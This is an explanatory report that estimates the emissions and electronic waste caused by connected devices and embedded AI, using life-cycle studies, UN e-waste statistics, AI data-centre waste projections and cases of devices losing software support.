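Electricity can cause most of the lifetime emissions of an always-on device that plugs into the wall. The Echo Pop draws about 1.1 watts when nobody is using it, because it has to listen for its wake word and stay connected to Wi-Fi and Amazon's servers. A low-power processor listens while the main processor sleeps, which is one way embedded AI can reduce electricity use. In measurements from customers' homes, the speaker used an average of 28 watt-hours a day, or about 51 kWh over five years. Tripati and colleagues attribute 57%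 of its lifetime emissions to electricity, but the share depends on the country where it is used. Based on Chen and colleagues' figures for national grids, 51 kWh causes about 34 kg of emissions in Australia, 14 kg in Britain and 3 kg in France, compared with 18 kg from the rest of the speaker's life cycle.

Making batteries causes far more emissions than supplying the same energy from the grid. An AA cell holds roughly three watt-hours, so a sensor that averages one milliwatt needs about three cells a year. Pirson and Bol use a figure of 0.19 kg of emissions for making each cell, or almost 0.6 kg a year for the sensor. The same energy from a British socket would cause 2.5 grams. After two and a half years, the replacement cells have caused as much emissions as making the original sensor did.

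A more efficient battery-powered sensor saves almost no electricity, but it can have considerably lower emissions because it needs fewer batteries. A one-milliwatt sensor needs 15 cells over five years, which account for 2.8 kg of emissions. The 1.7- to 6.9-fold saving that Karic and colleagues measured would reduce this to between two and nine cells and between 0.4 and 1.7 kg. The benefit is smaller for the many sensors that sleep most of the time and average well under a milliwatt.

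### Processing on the device or in the cloud

Supporters of embedded AI often expect it to save energy in networks and data centres as well, because the device sends less data. The potential saving depends on how much data the device would otherwise have sent.

*Life cycle assessment of an Internet of Things product* (Manz, Meyer and Baumgartner, 2021) estimates that a Bosch smoke detector that also measures air quality causes 321 kg CO2e over ten years, most of it from electricity. The detector runs on batteries, but its smart functions need a separate controller that draws 1.9 watts from the mains, or 166 kWh over ten years. The detector sends only about 1.2 megabytes a day, and handling that data for ten years takes about 0.2 kWh in the core of the network and 0.3 kWh in data centres. Moving all the processing onto the detector could therefore save at most about 0.5 kWh in the network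 core and data centres, a tiny fraction of what the controller uses.

The access network, which connects the home to the internet, is by far the largest item in their calculation, at 350 kWh. Manz and colleagues attributed the full four watts of the household's line to the smoke detector, although it sent only 0.5% of the household's data. For the home router, they attributed electricity to the detector in proportion to its share of the data. Doing the same for the line would reduce the 350 kWh to about 2 kWh, and total electricity use from 525 kWh to about 177 kWh. The line would exist without the detector, so the lower figure is a better guide to what the detector adds.

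The possible saving is much larger for cameras. At the rates Manz and colleagues use, the core network and data centres together use about 0.13 kWh per gigabyte, so a hypothetical camera that uploads a gigabyte a day would account for 47 kWh a year. If an additional one-watt processor could analyse the images inside the camera instead, it would use 9 kWh a year, giving a calculated net saving of 38 kWh. The real saving is probably smaller, because much network equipment draws nearly the same power whether or not one camera is transmitting. The processor and its memory also add between one and four kilograms to the camera's embodied emissions, by Pirson and Bol's values.

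The energy a device uses to run AI also depends on its processor. Chen and colleagues measured the energy that phone-class chips use for the basic operations of a neural network. Ordinary processors used 1.1 to 18 times as much energy as graphics processors. Dedicated AI processors used on average 23 to 70% less than graphics processors, depending on how coarsely the model rounded its numbers.

Using hardware that people already own avoids the emissions of making more. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025) proposes training large AI models on phones and laptops while they charge. It estimates that this could cut total emissions by a factor of six with phones and 3.5 with laptops, compared with data-centre hardware. Manufacturing causes over 80% of a mobile device's carbon footprint, and extra use adds little to it.

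### Estimates for the whole world

Pirson and Bol extended their method to all the connected devices that manufacturers would make in a year:

F = N × [α × S + (1 − α) × C]

Here N is the number of new devices, α is the share of simple ones, S is the footprint of a simple device, and C is the footprint of a complex one. S ranges from 0.3 to 1.3 kg and C from 16.6 to 47.4 kg, and the main results use the midpoints, about 0.8 and 32 kg. For 2027, the researchers used two values of N, which they got by extending different market forecasts. The results are in millions of tonnes (Mt) of CO2e.

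| Share of simple devices | Average per device | 5.55 billion new devices | 19.45 billion new devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.9 kg | 22 Mt | 77 Mt |
| 50% | 16.4 kg | 91 Mt | 319 Mt |
| 10% | 28.9 kg | 160 Mt | 562 Mt |

Doubling the highest result to correct for truncation gives 1,124 Mt. The mix of devices affects the total more than their number does. Reducing the share of simple devices from 90% to 10% multiplies emissions by more than seven, while using the higher forecast of device numbers multiplies them by 3.5. Even when 90% of the devices are simple, the other 10% cause about four fifths of the emissions.

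Recent counts rule out the higher forecast, which implied 75 billion devices in use at the end of 2025. The lower forecast implied 20.6 billion, which was nearly right. Both values of N are increases in the number of devices in use, so they exclude devices that replace old ones. Transforma Insights' forecast implies total sales of about 5.8 billion in 2027. The lower forecast's 5.55 billion is close to that only because it overestimates growth by roughly the number of replacements it leaves out.

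The scenarios with many complex devices also look too high, because few sensors, meters or shelf labels resemble the complex device. It combines the most demanding hardware in every block, including a motor, a screen and a casing of about a kilogram. Its footprint of 32 kg is more than twice that of the drone and three times that of the smart watch.

A rough alternative is to assume that manufacturing the average device causes emissions between those of the occupancy sensor and the smart watch. Making the 5.4 billion units expected to be sold in 2026 would then cause between 8 and 56 Mt, or 15 to 112 Mt after doubling. For comparison, Ericsson estimates that making phones, computers and home internet equipment caused 180 Mt in 2020. Electricity would add about 35 Mt a year if ten billion connected devices each drew one watt from the mains, assuming 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour.

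Pirson and Bol cite two earlier global estimates that differ about tenfold. Malmodin and Lundén estimated that connected devices add 185 to 200 Mt and concluded that this would not significantly change the footprint of digital technology. Their estimate is low for the equipment it covers, which includes 27 billion connectivity modules (more than all the connected devices in use today), 500 billion tags and a billion small base stations. That is an average of less than 0.4 kg per item.

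Das, by contrast, projected up to 2,000 Mt from manufacturing in 2025, assuming that the number of devices would grow exponentially and that the energy needed to make each one would rise every year. About five billion devices were sold in 2025, so that would mean 400 kg per device. Ericsson gives 350 kg for a desktop computer, so the projection was clearly far too high. Part of the error may come from a later conversion to CO2e, which Pirson and Bol note treated primary energy (the energy in the original fuel) as if it were electricity.

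Medical wearables will probably remain a small part of the total. Yang and colleagues project that yearly use will grow 42-fold to nearly two billion devices by 2050, causing 3.4 Mt of emissions a year. According to heise online, their slow scenario has 0.5 billion devices and their fast one 6 billion. The University of Chicago also mentions a cumulative 100 Mt by 2050. That does not fit the main scenario, since even 25 years at the 2050 level would add up to only 85 Mt. The larger figure may come from the fast scenario.

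### Disposable items and the best chip for each

Chips could spread much further if they became cheap enough for packaging. In *Lifetime-Aware Design for Item-Level Intelligence at the Extreme Edge*, Prakash, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) imagine putting processors in trillions of disposable items a year, such as food labels that detect spoilage and patches that monitor a patient. They use flexible chips, which are made by depositing thin transistors on plastic instead of etching them into silicon. These chips cost less and cause lower emissions than silicon chips, but they hold only tens of thousands of transistors and run at tens of kilohertz, tens of thousands of times slower than a phone. Several of the researchers work for Pragmatic Semiconductor, which makes such chips and supplied the data on manufacturing emissions.

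The design tool FlexiFlow selects the processor with the lowest total emissions for a given use. It compares three versions of a simple processor, which work through each 32-bit number one, four or eight bits at a time. The eight-bit version has about 1.5 times the area of the one-bit version, so making it causes more emissions. It draws 1.4 times the power but finishes in about a fifth of the time, so it uses 3.5 times less energy for each task.

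The best choice therefore depends on how long the item will be used. Suppose making the small processor causes 10 grams of CO2e and running it causes 1 gram a week, while the large one causes 15.4 grams and 0.29 grams a week. Making the large processor causes 5.4 grams more, but running it causes 0.71 grams less each week, so its total emissions are lower after about seven and a half weeks. In the study, the one-bit processor has the lowest emissions for a fetal heart monitor that a patient wears for one week, but the eight-bit one has the lowest for nine months. Using the one-bit processor for nine months would cause 1.62 times the emissions of the eight-bit one.

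The choice of algorithm can matter more. Prakash, Ahamed and colleagues compared two ways to detect spoiled beef: a method that checks each reading against a large stored set of examples, and logistic regression, which only multiplies the readings by a few weights and adds them up. The stored-example method was right 98.9% of the time and logistic regression 98.2%, but over a year the stored-example method caused 14.5 times the emissions. A food label usually lasts about a week, so the ratio for a real label could be quite different.

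Both comparisons cover only the processor and its memory. The table gives the paper's estimates for three versions of a complete food label. It also shows the emissions from making a trillion of each version, and the share of otherwise wasted beef that the labels would have to save if every kilogram sold in the United States had one.

| Version of the label | Emissions per label | One trillion labels | Wasted beef to save |
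|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible chip and sensor, thin battery | 0.011 kg | 11 Mt | 0.24% |
| Flexible chip, silicon sensor, alkaline battery | 0.128 kg | 128 Mt | 2.85% |
| Conventional silicon system | 2.66 kg | 2,660 Mt | 59% |

In the second version, the sensor and battery cause at least 95% of the emissions, so improving the chip further would hardly reduce the total. The first version is the most speculative because nobody has published a life-cycle assessment of a flexible gas sensor, and the sensor was assumed to cause the same emissions as the chip.

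Beef is also a favourable example, because producing a kilogram causes about 14.5 kg CO2e and Americans waste 31% of their beef. If a food caused only 0.5 kg CO2e per kilogram and was wasted at the same rate, the first label would have to prevent 7% of the waste and the second 83%.

Prakash, Ahamed and colleagues warn that the rebound effect could cancel such improvements. A 62% increase in the number of items would cancel a 1.62-fold reduction, and a 14.5-fold increase would cancel a 14.5-fold reduction. A trillion items a year would be about 200 times the number of connected devices sold in 2025. Five billion devices with the conventional silicon system would cause 13 Mt of emissions, and a trillion with the fully flexible one would cause 11 Mt, so growth on that scale would cancel almost all of a 245-fold improvement per device.

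### Devices without batteries

A battery-free device collects its energy from light, heat, movement or radio waves, so it needs no replacement batteries. Pirson and Bol leave such devices out of their model, but they point out that these devices need other hardware, such as a harvester, a capacitor to store energy and a chip to manage the power.

As with flexible chips, the best design depends on lifetime. Suppose the additional hardware causes 0.6 kg CO2e. In a sensor that averages one milliwatt, it avoids almost 0.6 kg of battery emissions a year, so it offsets its own emissions in about a year. At a tenth of a milliwatt, this takes more than ten years, and the sensor may have failed by then. In a patch that lasts two weeks on a coin cell, the hardware never offsets its emissions, because the coin cell it replaces causes only about 0.02 kg. The best design also depends on location, because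 a solar cell in a dark stairwell has to be much larger than one on a roof.

Battery-free sensors also remove a practical limit on the number of devices, because nobody has to visit them to change the cells. Over five years, the one-milliwatt sensor causes about 4 kg of emissions with AA cells and about 1.8 kg without batteries. An owner who installs two and a quarter times as many sensors because they need no maintenance cancels the emissions savings and has more than twice as many circuit boards to discard.

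## How much electronic waste there is, and how much comes from connected devices

Electronic waste consists mostly of things much heavier than a discarded sensor. According to *The global E-waste monitor 2024* (Baldé, Kuehr and colleagues, 2024), published by the ITU and the United Nations Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR), people threw away 62 Mt of electrical equipment in 2022, or 7.8 kg per person. The total was 34 Mt in 2010, and the researchers expect it to reach 82 Mt in 2030.

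Only 13.8 Mt of the 2022 total, or 22.3%, was officially recorded as properly collected and recycled. Of the rest, about 14 Mt ended up in ordinary rubbish. Businesses outside the official schemes handled roughly 16 Mt in richer countries, and another 18 Mt was handled in poorer countries, mostly by informal workers. All these routes, including official recycling, returned about 19 Mt of material to use, mainly iron and other common metals. The 22.3% figure therefore understates how much gets recycled, though the unofficial routes often release mercury, lead and other pollutants.

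No newer global edition had appeared by early December 2026. The announcement of E-waste Monitor's *E-waste Statistics Guidelines (Third Edition)* still gives the 62 Mt figure, and a report from E-waste Monitor (2026) covers only Kenya, which produced an estimated 56,000 tonnes in 2025.

### Calculating waste from sales

Nobody weighs the world's e-waste. Analysts calculate it from sales and from how long products last:

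W(t) = Σ S(t − a) × d(a)

The weight of waste in year t, W(t), is the sum of S(t − a) × d(a) over all ages a, where S(t − a) is the weight of products sold a years earlier and d(a) is the share of products that owners discard at age a. Baldé and colleagues sort equipment into 54 product groups so that the calculation can use different lifetimes for, say, kettles and solar panels.

Suppose a country's shops sell 120 tonnes of smart lamps in 2021, 150 tonnes in 2022 and 180 tonnes in 2023. If half the lamps last three years and half last four, waste in 2025 is half of the 2022 sales plus half of the 2021 sales, or 75 + 60 = 135 tonnes. If owners instead discard every lamp a year earlier, waste in 2025 is 90 + 75 = 165 tonnes, but an analyst who still uses the old lifetimes will report 135. If embedded AI shortens the lives of products, global e-waste totals may therefore leave out the extra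 waste until somebody measures lifetimes again.

The method also includes a long delay between sale and disposal. Manufacturers sold 62 Mt of equipment in 2010, the same weight that people discarded in 2022. Sales in 2022 were 96 Mt. Much of the waste that Baldé and colleagues expect in 2030 is therefore already in homes and offices.

Even so, the forecast for 2030 has risen. *Global E-Waste Surging* (2020), the United Nations University's summary of the previous edition, estimated e-waste at 53.6 Mt in 2019 and forecast 74 Mt for 2030, 8 Mt less than the current forecast. A straight line between those two figures gives 59 Mt for 2022, about 3 Mt below the later estimate for that year. The other 5 Mt of the gap comes from faster expected growth, about 2.5 Mt a year instead of 1.9. Baldé and colleagues also rebuilt their whole series with new country data, so part of the increase is a correction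 and doesn't mean people are discarding more than the earlier edition predicted.

### What people throw away

Small equipment, the largest category of electronic waste, includes most products that could contain embedded AI, such as toys, small medical devices and control instruments. It also includes vacuum cleaners and microwave ovens, which probably weigh far more in total than all the sensors in the category.

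| Category | Waste in 2022 | Share of total | Recorded as properly recycled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small equipment | 20.4 Mt | 33% | 12% |
| Large equipment, without solar panels | 15.1 Mt | 24% | 34% |
| Cooling and heating equipment, such as refrigerators | 13.3 Mt | 21% | 27% |
| Screens and monitors, including laptops and tablets | 5.9 Mt | 10% | 25% |
| Small IT and telecoms equipment, including phones | 4.9 Mt | 8% | 22% |
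| Lamps | 1.9 Mt | 3% | 5% |
| Solar panels | 0.6 Mt | 1% | 17% |

The two editions show that waste from small equipment grew by 3.0 Mt between 2019 and 2022, from large equipment including solar panels by 2.6 Mt, and from cooling and heating equipment by 2.5 Mt. These differences are approximate because the data series was rebuilt. UNU attributed the earlier growth in such products mainly to lower-income countries, where they improve living standards. A family that buys its first refrigerator adds tens of kilograms to future waste, as much as several hundred sensors. Solar panels will add more as the first large installations wear out. Baldé and colleagues expect panel waste to quadruple to 2.4 Mt by 2030, an increase that accounts for 9% of the total growth they forecast.

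The EU collected 12.3 kg of e-waste per person, according to its statistics office, Eurostat (*12.3 kg of e-waste per person collected in the EU*, 2026). Sales of electrical equipment rose from 18.1 kg per person in 2015 to 32.4 kg in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's growing tech demand fuels e-waste surge, but collection lags behind* (2026). Large items such as washing machines, dishwashers and solar panels were the main cause of the rise. If the average European bought three connected devices a year at 100 grams each, they would weigh 0.3 kg in total, about 1% of 2024 sales and 2% of the increase since 2015.

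Part of the increase may come from a change in the rules. Eurostat's *Waste statistics* (2025) explains that the EU's e-waste law covered only ten listed categories until August 2018, when it expanded to nearly all electrical equipment. The 2024 figure could therefore include products that nobody had to report in 2015.

Collection rose from 7.3 to 12.3 kg per person over the same years. The gap between sales and collection includes equipment still in use or stored at home, according to *Some 12.3 kg of e-waste per person collected in the EU* (Wright, 2026), so it overstates the failure to recycle. Spain is an extreme case, with sales of 36 kg per person and collection of 9.3 kg, or 26% of sales. Solar panels, which last about 22 years, made up more than 40% of the weight sold there, according to *España recoge 9,3 kilos de residuos electrónicos por persona* (2026). Without them, collection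 would be at least 43% of sales.

The EU's main collection target has this flaw because it compares the weight collected with average annual sales over the previous three years. The EU reached 37.5% by that measure in 2023. The target was 65%, and only Bulgaria, Latvia and Slovakia met it. Governments may instead compare collection with the waste their country is estimated to produce that year. This suits long-lived products better, but it depends on the same assumptions about lifetimes as the global total.

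### The share from connected devices

E-waste statistics do not separate connected products from others. Analysts classify equipment by function, size and material, so a toy with Wi-Fi counts as a toy. To estimate roughly what share of e-waste comes from connected devices, we need figures from other sources for how many of these devices people discard and how much they weigh on average.

Some of the 5.4 billion units expected to be sold in 2026 will replace old devices, and the rest will add to the number in use. That number will rise by about 1.8 billion at Transforma Insights' growth rate, which means about 3.6 billion devices will go out of use. At IoT Analytics' faster rate, it will rise by 2.7 billion, and 2.7 billion will go out of use. About three billion devices a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many go out of use for now. All 5.4 billion new units will eventually become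 waste, as will the 10.4 billion forecast for 2035.

Few published sources give device weights. Baldé and colleagues give 50 grams for an e-cigarette, a similar product that combines a battery, a circuit board and a plastic case. The occupancy sensor examined by Pirson and Bol has a 70-gram casing and probably weighs about 100 grams with its circuit board and two AAA cells. A figure of 300 grams allows for heavier devices such as speakers and cameras.

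The first two rows below give the result as a percentage of 72 Mt, the e-waste total for 2026 if it grows by the same amount each year from the 2022 estimate to the 2030 forecast. The last row uses 95 Mt, the total for 2035 if that growth continues.

| Devices discarded in a year | At 50 g each | At 100 g each | At 300 g each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, roughly the 2026 level | 0.15 Mt (0.2%) | 0.30 Mt (0.4%) | 0.90 Mt (1.3%) |
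| 5.4 billion, all units sold in 2026 | 0.27 Mt (0.4%) | 0.54 Mt (0.8%) | 1.62 Mt (2.3%) |
| 10.4 billion, all units sold in 2035 | 0.52 Mt (0.6%) | 1.04 Mt (1.1%) | 3.12 Mt (3.3%) |

Connected devices most likely make up less than 1% of e-waste today, and doubling their number would not raise that share much above 1% unless they also became heavier. Their share of the growth in e-waste is somewhat larger. Transforma Insights forecasts that annual sales will rise by about 0.54 billion units each year. At 100 grams per device, this would eventually raise annual e-waste by 54,000 tonnes each year, or about 2% of the growth in e-waste. At 300 grams, it would be 6%.

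E-cigarettes are a useful test case because they added a battery and a circuit board to a product that had no electronics. Shops sold about 844 million of them in 2022. At 50 grams each, they weighed 42,000 tonnes in total, less than 0.1% of that year's e-waste. Baldé and colleagues cite a forecast that the market's value will grow by 31% a year until 2030. If the weight grew equally fast, it would reach about 370,000 tonnes in 2030, less than 0.5% of that year's e-waste.

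Disposable items could change the estimate if they became as numerous as Prakash, Ahamed and colleagues imagine. A trillion food labels at one gram each would weigh 1 Mt, about twice as much as all the connected devices sold in 2026 at 100 grams each. Every label would also end up in a kitchen bin with the packaging, where no existing e-waste collection scheme would recover it.

The estimate is weakest in its treatment of large appliances, because a washing machine with Wi-Fi is also a connected device. If only 1% of the 5.4 billion units were 70-kg washing machines, they would weigh 3.8 Mt, seven times the total at 100 grams per unit. But most of their owners would have bought a washing machine anyway, and the connection adds perhaps a few dozen grams. The machine's full weight therefore belongs in a count of discarded connected equipment, but it greatly overstates the waste that the connection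 causes.

The exception is a machine that fails or loses support because of its electronics. Replacing a 70-kg washing machine every eight years instead of every twelve adds an average of 2.9 kg of waste a year, as much as discarding 29 sensors of 100 grams each. Embedded AI could therefore add more waste by shortening the lives of a few heavy appliances than by adding many small devices to a home.

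### How e-waste can become lighter

The weight of e-waste can fall even when people own more electronics. *The evolution of consumer electronic waste in the United States* (Althaf, Babbitt and Chen, 2020) found that the weight of electronics discarded by American households had been declining since about 2015. The main reason was that people had already got rid of most of their cathode-ray-tube televisions and monitors, which were far heavier than the flat screens that replaced them.

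UNU reports a similar change worldwide. Waste from screens and monitors decreased slightly after 2014, presumably by 1% a year, while every other category grew. UNU also attributes the decrease to lighter flat panels replacing heavy tubes.

A tube television could easily weigh 30 kg, as much as 300 small sensors. If a household threw out a television like that in 2012 and has discarded 100 of these sensors since then, the sensors weigh a third as much in total. Statistics that record only weight would show a decrease in waste, even though collectors would have 100 objects to find instead of one.

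The American study is good evidence that device counts don't measure total weight, but it does not show that e-waste will keep shrinking. The switch to flat screens can happen only once, and embedded AI had nothing to do with the decline. The study also left out refrigerators, washing machines and other large appliances, which account for much of the global growth in e-waste. An AI device would reduce weight in the same way only if it replaced something heavy, such as a large control cabinet in a factory, but most sensors are added to existing equipment.

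### What weight leaves out

Sensors are harder to collect than the same weight of washing machines. A 70 kg washing machine weighs as much as 700 sensors of 100 g each, many of which would be in different buildings. Owners also rarely throw a washing machine out with household rubbish, and its metal is valuable enough for scrap dealers to collect. The EEA, the EU's environment agency, lists throwing electronics away in ordinary rubbish and storing old equipment at home among the main reasons countries miss their collection targets. In a survey of more than 8,000 European households, 13% said they kept old electronics such as headphones and remote controls out of emotional attachment.

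The global figures fit this explanation: official recycling rates are 12% for small equipment and 34% for large. The low rate for small equipment only slightly raises connected devices' share of the e-waste that isn't officially recycled. If people discarded 0.54 Mt of these devices and official schemes collected 12%, about 0.48 Mt would remain uncollected by those schemes. In 2022 that would have been 1.0% of all e-waste outside official recycling, compared with the devices' 0.9% share of all e-waste. Poor collection matters more because of what the devices contain than because of this difference in share.

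#### Batteries

Baldé and colleagues do not treat batteries as electrical equipment, because most countries regulate them as a separate kind of waste. Used batteries from sensors are therefore counted in different statistics, though they can weigh more than the sensor itself. A sensor that draws one milliwatt uses 15 AA batteries over five years. At 23 grams each, they weigh 345 grams, more than three times as much as the sensor. Processing data on the chip can reduce this waste and the emissions from making the batteries.

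The first global survey of battery waste, published on 3 December 2026, found that people and businesses discarded 15.6 Mt of batteries in 2024 and that 43% of them had no record of proper treatment (UNITAR, 2026). The survey's forecast for 2030 is more than 22 Mt, according to SMC España's *La ONU constata un gran aumento de las baterías usadas* (2026). In comments to SMC España, climate researcher Mikel González attributes the growth to electric vehicles and grid storage. Sensors are again a small part of the weight. If five billion connected devices each used one AA cell a year, the cells would weigh 0.115 Mt, or 0.7% of all battery waste in 2024.

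A small battery sealed inside a product can cause more problems than its weight suggests. Lithium cells may catch fire if a waste lorry or shredder crushes them, and recyclers who want to remove them first have to open every device by hand.

#### Toxic substances

Baldé and colleagues estimate that e-waste that is not properly treated releases about 58 tonnes of mercury and 45,000 tonnes of plastics containing brominated flame retardants each year. The mercury is less than one part in a million of the total weight of e-waste, but it damages the brain. The researchers value the harm to people and the environment from the mercury, plastics, lead and greenhouse gases at $78 billion a year.

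Connected devices probably contribute less than their share of the mercury in electronic waste, but they may contribute more than their share of other toxic substances. UNU traces the mercury to fluorescent lamps, monitors and circuit boards, and most new sensors have no fluorescent lamp or monitor. They do have circuit boards, which often contain flame retardants, and the board makes up a larger part of a sensor than of a dishwasher. Nobody appears to have measured the toxic content of discarded connected devices as a group, so their overall effect is uncertain.

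Weight also understates the harm from some heavy products. Discarded refrigerators and air conditioners released refrigerants equivalent to 98 Mt of CO2 in 2019, according to UNU. That is close to the upper estimate of 112 Mt given earlier for making all the connected devices sold in 2026. Authorities with a limited budget might therefore prevent more warming by collecting old refrigerators than by collecting old sensors.

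#### Scarce and valuable metals

The metals in 2022's e-waste were worth about $91 billion, including $19 billion of copper, $16 billion of iron and $15 billion of gold, which weighed a tiny fraction as much as the iron. Recyclers recovered 19 Mt of materials, of which only about 300 tonnes were precious and platinum-group metals.

An average kilogram of e-waste contains metals worth about $1.50, so a 100-gram device of average composition contains 15 cents' worth. Even if a metal-rich circuit board made the device worth five times as much, 75 cents would not cover a trip to collect it. Most of the metals in scattered small devices will therefore probably be lost unless a deposit, a law or a convenient drop-off point makes collection worthwhile. Prices are an even greater obstacle to recycling rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Recycling supplies only about 1%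 of demand for them because new material is too cheap for large-scale recycling to compete.

The total weight of electronic waste is useful for planning transport and recycling plants, but it is a poor guide to whether a billion small sensors matter. Countries could get better information by also reporting the number of devices and the amounts of particular materials.

### AI hardware in data centres and elsewhere

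The Basel Action Network (BAN), which campaigns against exports of toxic waste, published *AI E-Waste May be 40 to 60 Times What Has Been Estimated* in September 2026. It projects that AI will cause owners to retire between 8.6 and 13.1 Mt of equipment a year by 2030. The upper figure would equal 16% of all the e-waste that Baldé and colleagues expect that year, far more than any estimate above for connected devices.

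Very little of the difference can come from small sensors. If AI made all of the 23 to 24 billion connected devices now in use obsolete at once, and each weighed 100 grams, they would create about 2.4 Mt of waste, one time. BAN's lower estimate is more than three times that amount every year.

BAN combines two kinds of equipment. The first is all electrical equipment in AI data centres, including servers, power distribution, backup batteries and cooling. The second, which BAN calls the "AI Waste Contagion", is equipment outside data centres that owners retire early because AI has made it obsolete. This includes personal computers, phones, edge devices (equipment that processes data near where it is collected) and telecommunications networks.

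BAN compares its own estimate with a low one, probably that of the data scientist Alex de Vries-Gao. De Vries-Gao expects AI servers to produce between 131,000 and 224,800 tonnes of e-waste a year by 2030, according to *Study cuts projected AI server e-waste by 90%* (Resource Recycling, 2026). BAN's range is 38 to 58 times the higher figure.

De Vries-Gao's estimate was about a tenth of an earlier projection by Wang and colleagues, who derived the number of servers from forecasts of computing demand. De Vries-Gao started from how many AI chips the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package, because the supply of chips limits how many servers can be built. He also assumed that servers last four to six years instead of three, and allowed for AI that runs on shared machines.

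BAN attributes most of the gap to its wider scope, but counting more equipment inside data centres seems to explain only part of it. BAN says servers, AI chips and racks make up 13% of a data centre's equipment by weight. Dividing de Vries-Gao's range by 0.13 gives 1.0 to 1.7 Mt a year for all the equipment. This estimate is probably too high, because cooling and power equipment usually lasts longer than servers, yet BAN's total is still at least five times as large. The rest of the gap must come from faster construction, shorter lifetimes or devices outside data centres.

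The assumption of faster construction is questionable because BAN's model starts from the industry's stated construction plans, including a McKinsey estimate of nearly $7 trillion in spending between 2025 and 2030, and companies may not build everything they announce. Limits on chip production led de Vries-Gao to reduce the earlier projection. BAN's figure could also be too low. Heffernan (2026), in *Potential increase of AI-driven e-scrap higher than previously estimated*, mentions equipment upgrades and laws that require data to stay within a country, which may lead companies to build more data centres.

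### Whether AI makes ordinary devices obsolete

BAN's announcement gives separate figures for equipment inside and outside data centres only for 2050, when it projects 15.5 Mt of waste a year from inside them and 16.2 to 30.7 Mt from outside. More than half of the projected total therefore depends on the assumption that AI shortens the lives of other products.

If an owner discards a phone in 2030 instead of 2032, it becomes waste two years earlier, but the ordinary forecast for 2032 already includes it. Yearly waste stays higher only if people keep replacing their devices sooner.

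For shorter lifetimes alone to add 16.2 to 30.7 Mt of e-waste in 2050, the lifetimes of screens, computers, phones and small telecoms equipment would have to fall by 36 to 51%, assuming the same number of products in use. A laptop that now lasts five years would last between 2.4 and 3.2 years. This calculation uses the roughly 165 Mt of ordinary e-waste in 2050 implied by BAN's global totals, which matches the UN forecast extended at a constant 3.6% a year. (Adding 2.5 Mt a year instead would give 132 Mt.) The four product groups make up about 17% of e-waste today. At the same share, they would account for 29 Mt in 2050, and the additional waste would raise that by 56 to 106%. Lifetimes would fall less if much of the additional waste came from heavy network equipment, which the calculation mostly leaves out.

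A change of that size is possible for some products, as Apple's restriction of its AI features to new iPhones suggests. But the phone market in 2026 is moving in the opposite direction because of the memory shortage that AI data centres caused. IDC's forecasts imply that manufacturers will ship about 25% fewer smartphones in 2027 than in 2025. Unless many people give up smartphones, owners will have to keep theirs longer. Growth in AI can therefore lengthen the lives of ordinary devices as well as shorten them. However, the shortage may be temporary, and owners who have postponed a purchase could later replace their phones all at once, so two years of falling sales do not refute a projection for 2050.

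The assumption is most plausible for phones and computers that have to run large models themselves, since those models need more memory than older hardware has. It is less plausible for products that send requests to a data centre, where the company can install a better model without changing the device. It is also less plausible for many small sensors. An old soil sensor can keep supplying readings to a new model as long as its battery, radio and supporting service still work.

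## Why connected devices are discarded early

The sooner devices fail or lose support, the more replacements factories have to make. If the number of devices in use stays constant,

devices discarded per year = devices in use ÷ average lifetime in years

If people own one billion devices and each lasts ten years, they discard 100 million a year. If each lasts only three years, they discard 333 million a year while owning the same number. At 100 grams each, that is 33,000 tonnes of waste a year instead of 10,000. An extra year of life avoids the most waste when lifetimes are short. Going from three years to four avoids 83 million discarded devices a year, while going from nine to ten avoids only 11 million.

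The average lifetime today is probably a little over five years. Transforma Insights' forecast implies that 3.6 billion devices will go out of use in 2026. If sales have always grown at the rate it expects, about 7.6% a year, annual sales were 3.6 billion about five and a half years ago, so the devices owners are now discarding are roughly that old.

A connected device lasts only as long as the first part to fail that its owner cannot replace. Suppose a camera's circuit board would last twelve years, its maker supports the app for six, and its sealed battery lasts three. The owner would discard the camera after three years, even if the maker supported the app for longer. If the owner could replace the battery, the camera would last six years, until app support ended.

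### When software support ends

In January 2026 the electronics maker Belkin closed the app and online service for 27 models in its Wemo range of smart plugs, switches and household appliances. 9to5Mac's *PSA* (2026) lists when Belkin last sold each model. For one smart plug the date was November 2023, so its last buyers got little more than two years of full service. Belkin stopped selling ten of the 27 models in the five years before the shutdown.

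Owners who had connected these devices to HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling home equipment, could still control them with an app. According to AppleInsider, most Wemo products made after 2021 are compatible with HomeKit. A compatible switch could still lose its smart functions, however, because its owner had no Apple device.

Google's oldest Nest thermostats had a much longer life. They went on sale between 2011 and 2014 and lost their connection to Google's apps on 25 October 2025. Google said it ended support because the old hardware had become hard to update. Owners can still control the heating by hand, but according to Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*, the thermostats no longer have the connected feature that adjusts the heating when people leave or come home. An owner who keeps the old thermostat avoids the waste but may lose part of the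 energy saving that justified buying it. Google also offered owners in the United States and Canada nearly 50% off a new model, which compensates them but encourages them to replace a working device.

The AI Pin, a wearable voice assistant from the start-up Humane, lasted less than a year. It shipped in April 2024, and Humane switched off its servers on 28 February 2025 after selling most of its other assets to HP (Nolan, 2025, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*). The pin's AI depended on those servers, so little still worked beyond functions such as showing the battery level. Humane advised owners to recycle it (404 Media, 2025). The pin cost $699, but Humane refunded only customers who were still within 90 days of purchase.

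A shutdown therefore causes less waste when the device is still useful without its service. A refrigerator still cools food, while an AI Pin has no other use. However, Hively (2026) warns in *What Happens After Your Smart Fridge Stops Getting Software Updates?* that a smart refrigerator can lose its smart features after a few years and become a security risk.

Buyers can rarely find out in advance how long support will last. *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), a paper by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, examined 184 connected products, from light bulbs to hearing aids. Staff found no support period or end date on 163 of the product pages (88.6%). A Google search turned up the information for 43 of those products, but staff could not find it for the other 120, or 65% of the sample. Two product pages promised "lifetime" support, but the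 makers' support pages gave 2028 as the end date for one device and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021.

The staff spent at most three minutes on each search and did not open manuals or warranties, so some makers may have stated a support period there. The sample also came largely from lists of recommended products, and cheap products from unknown brands could well do worse.

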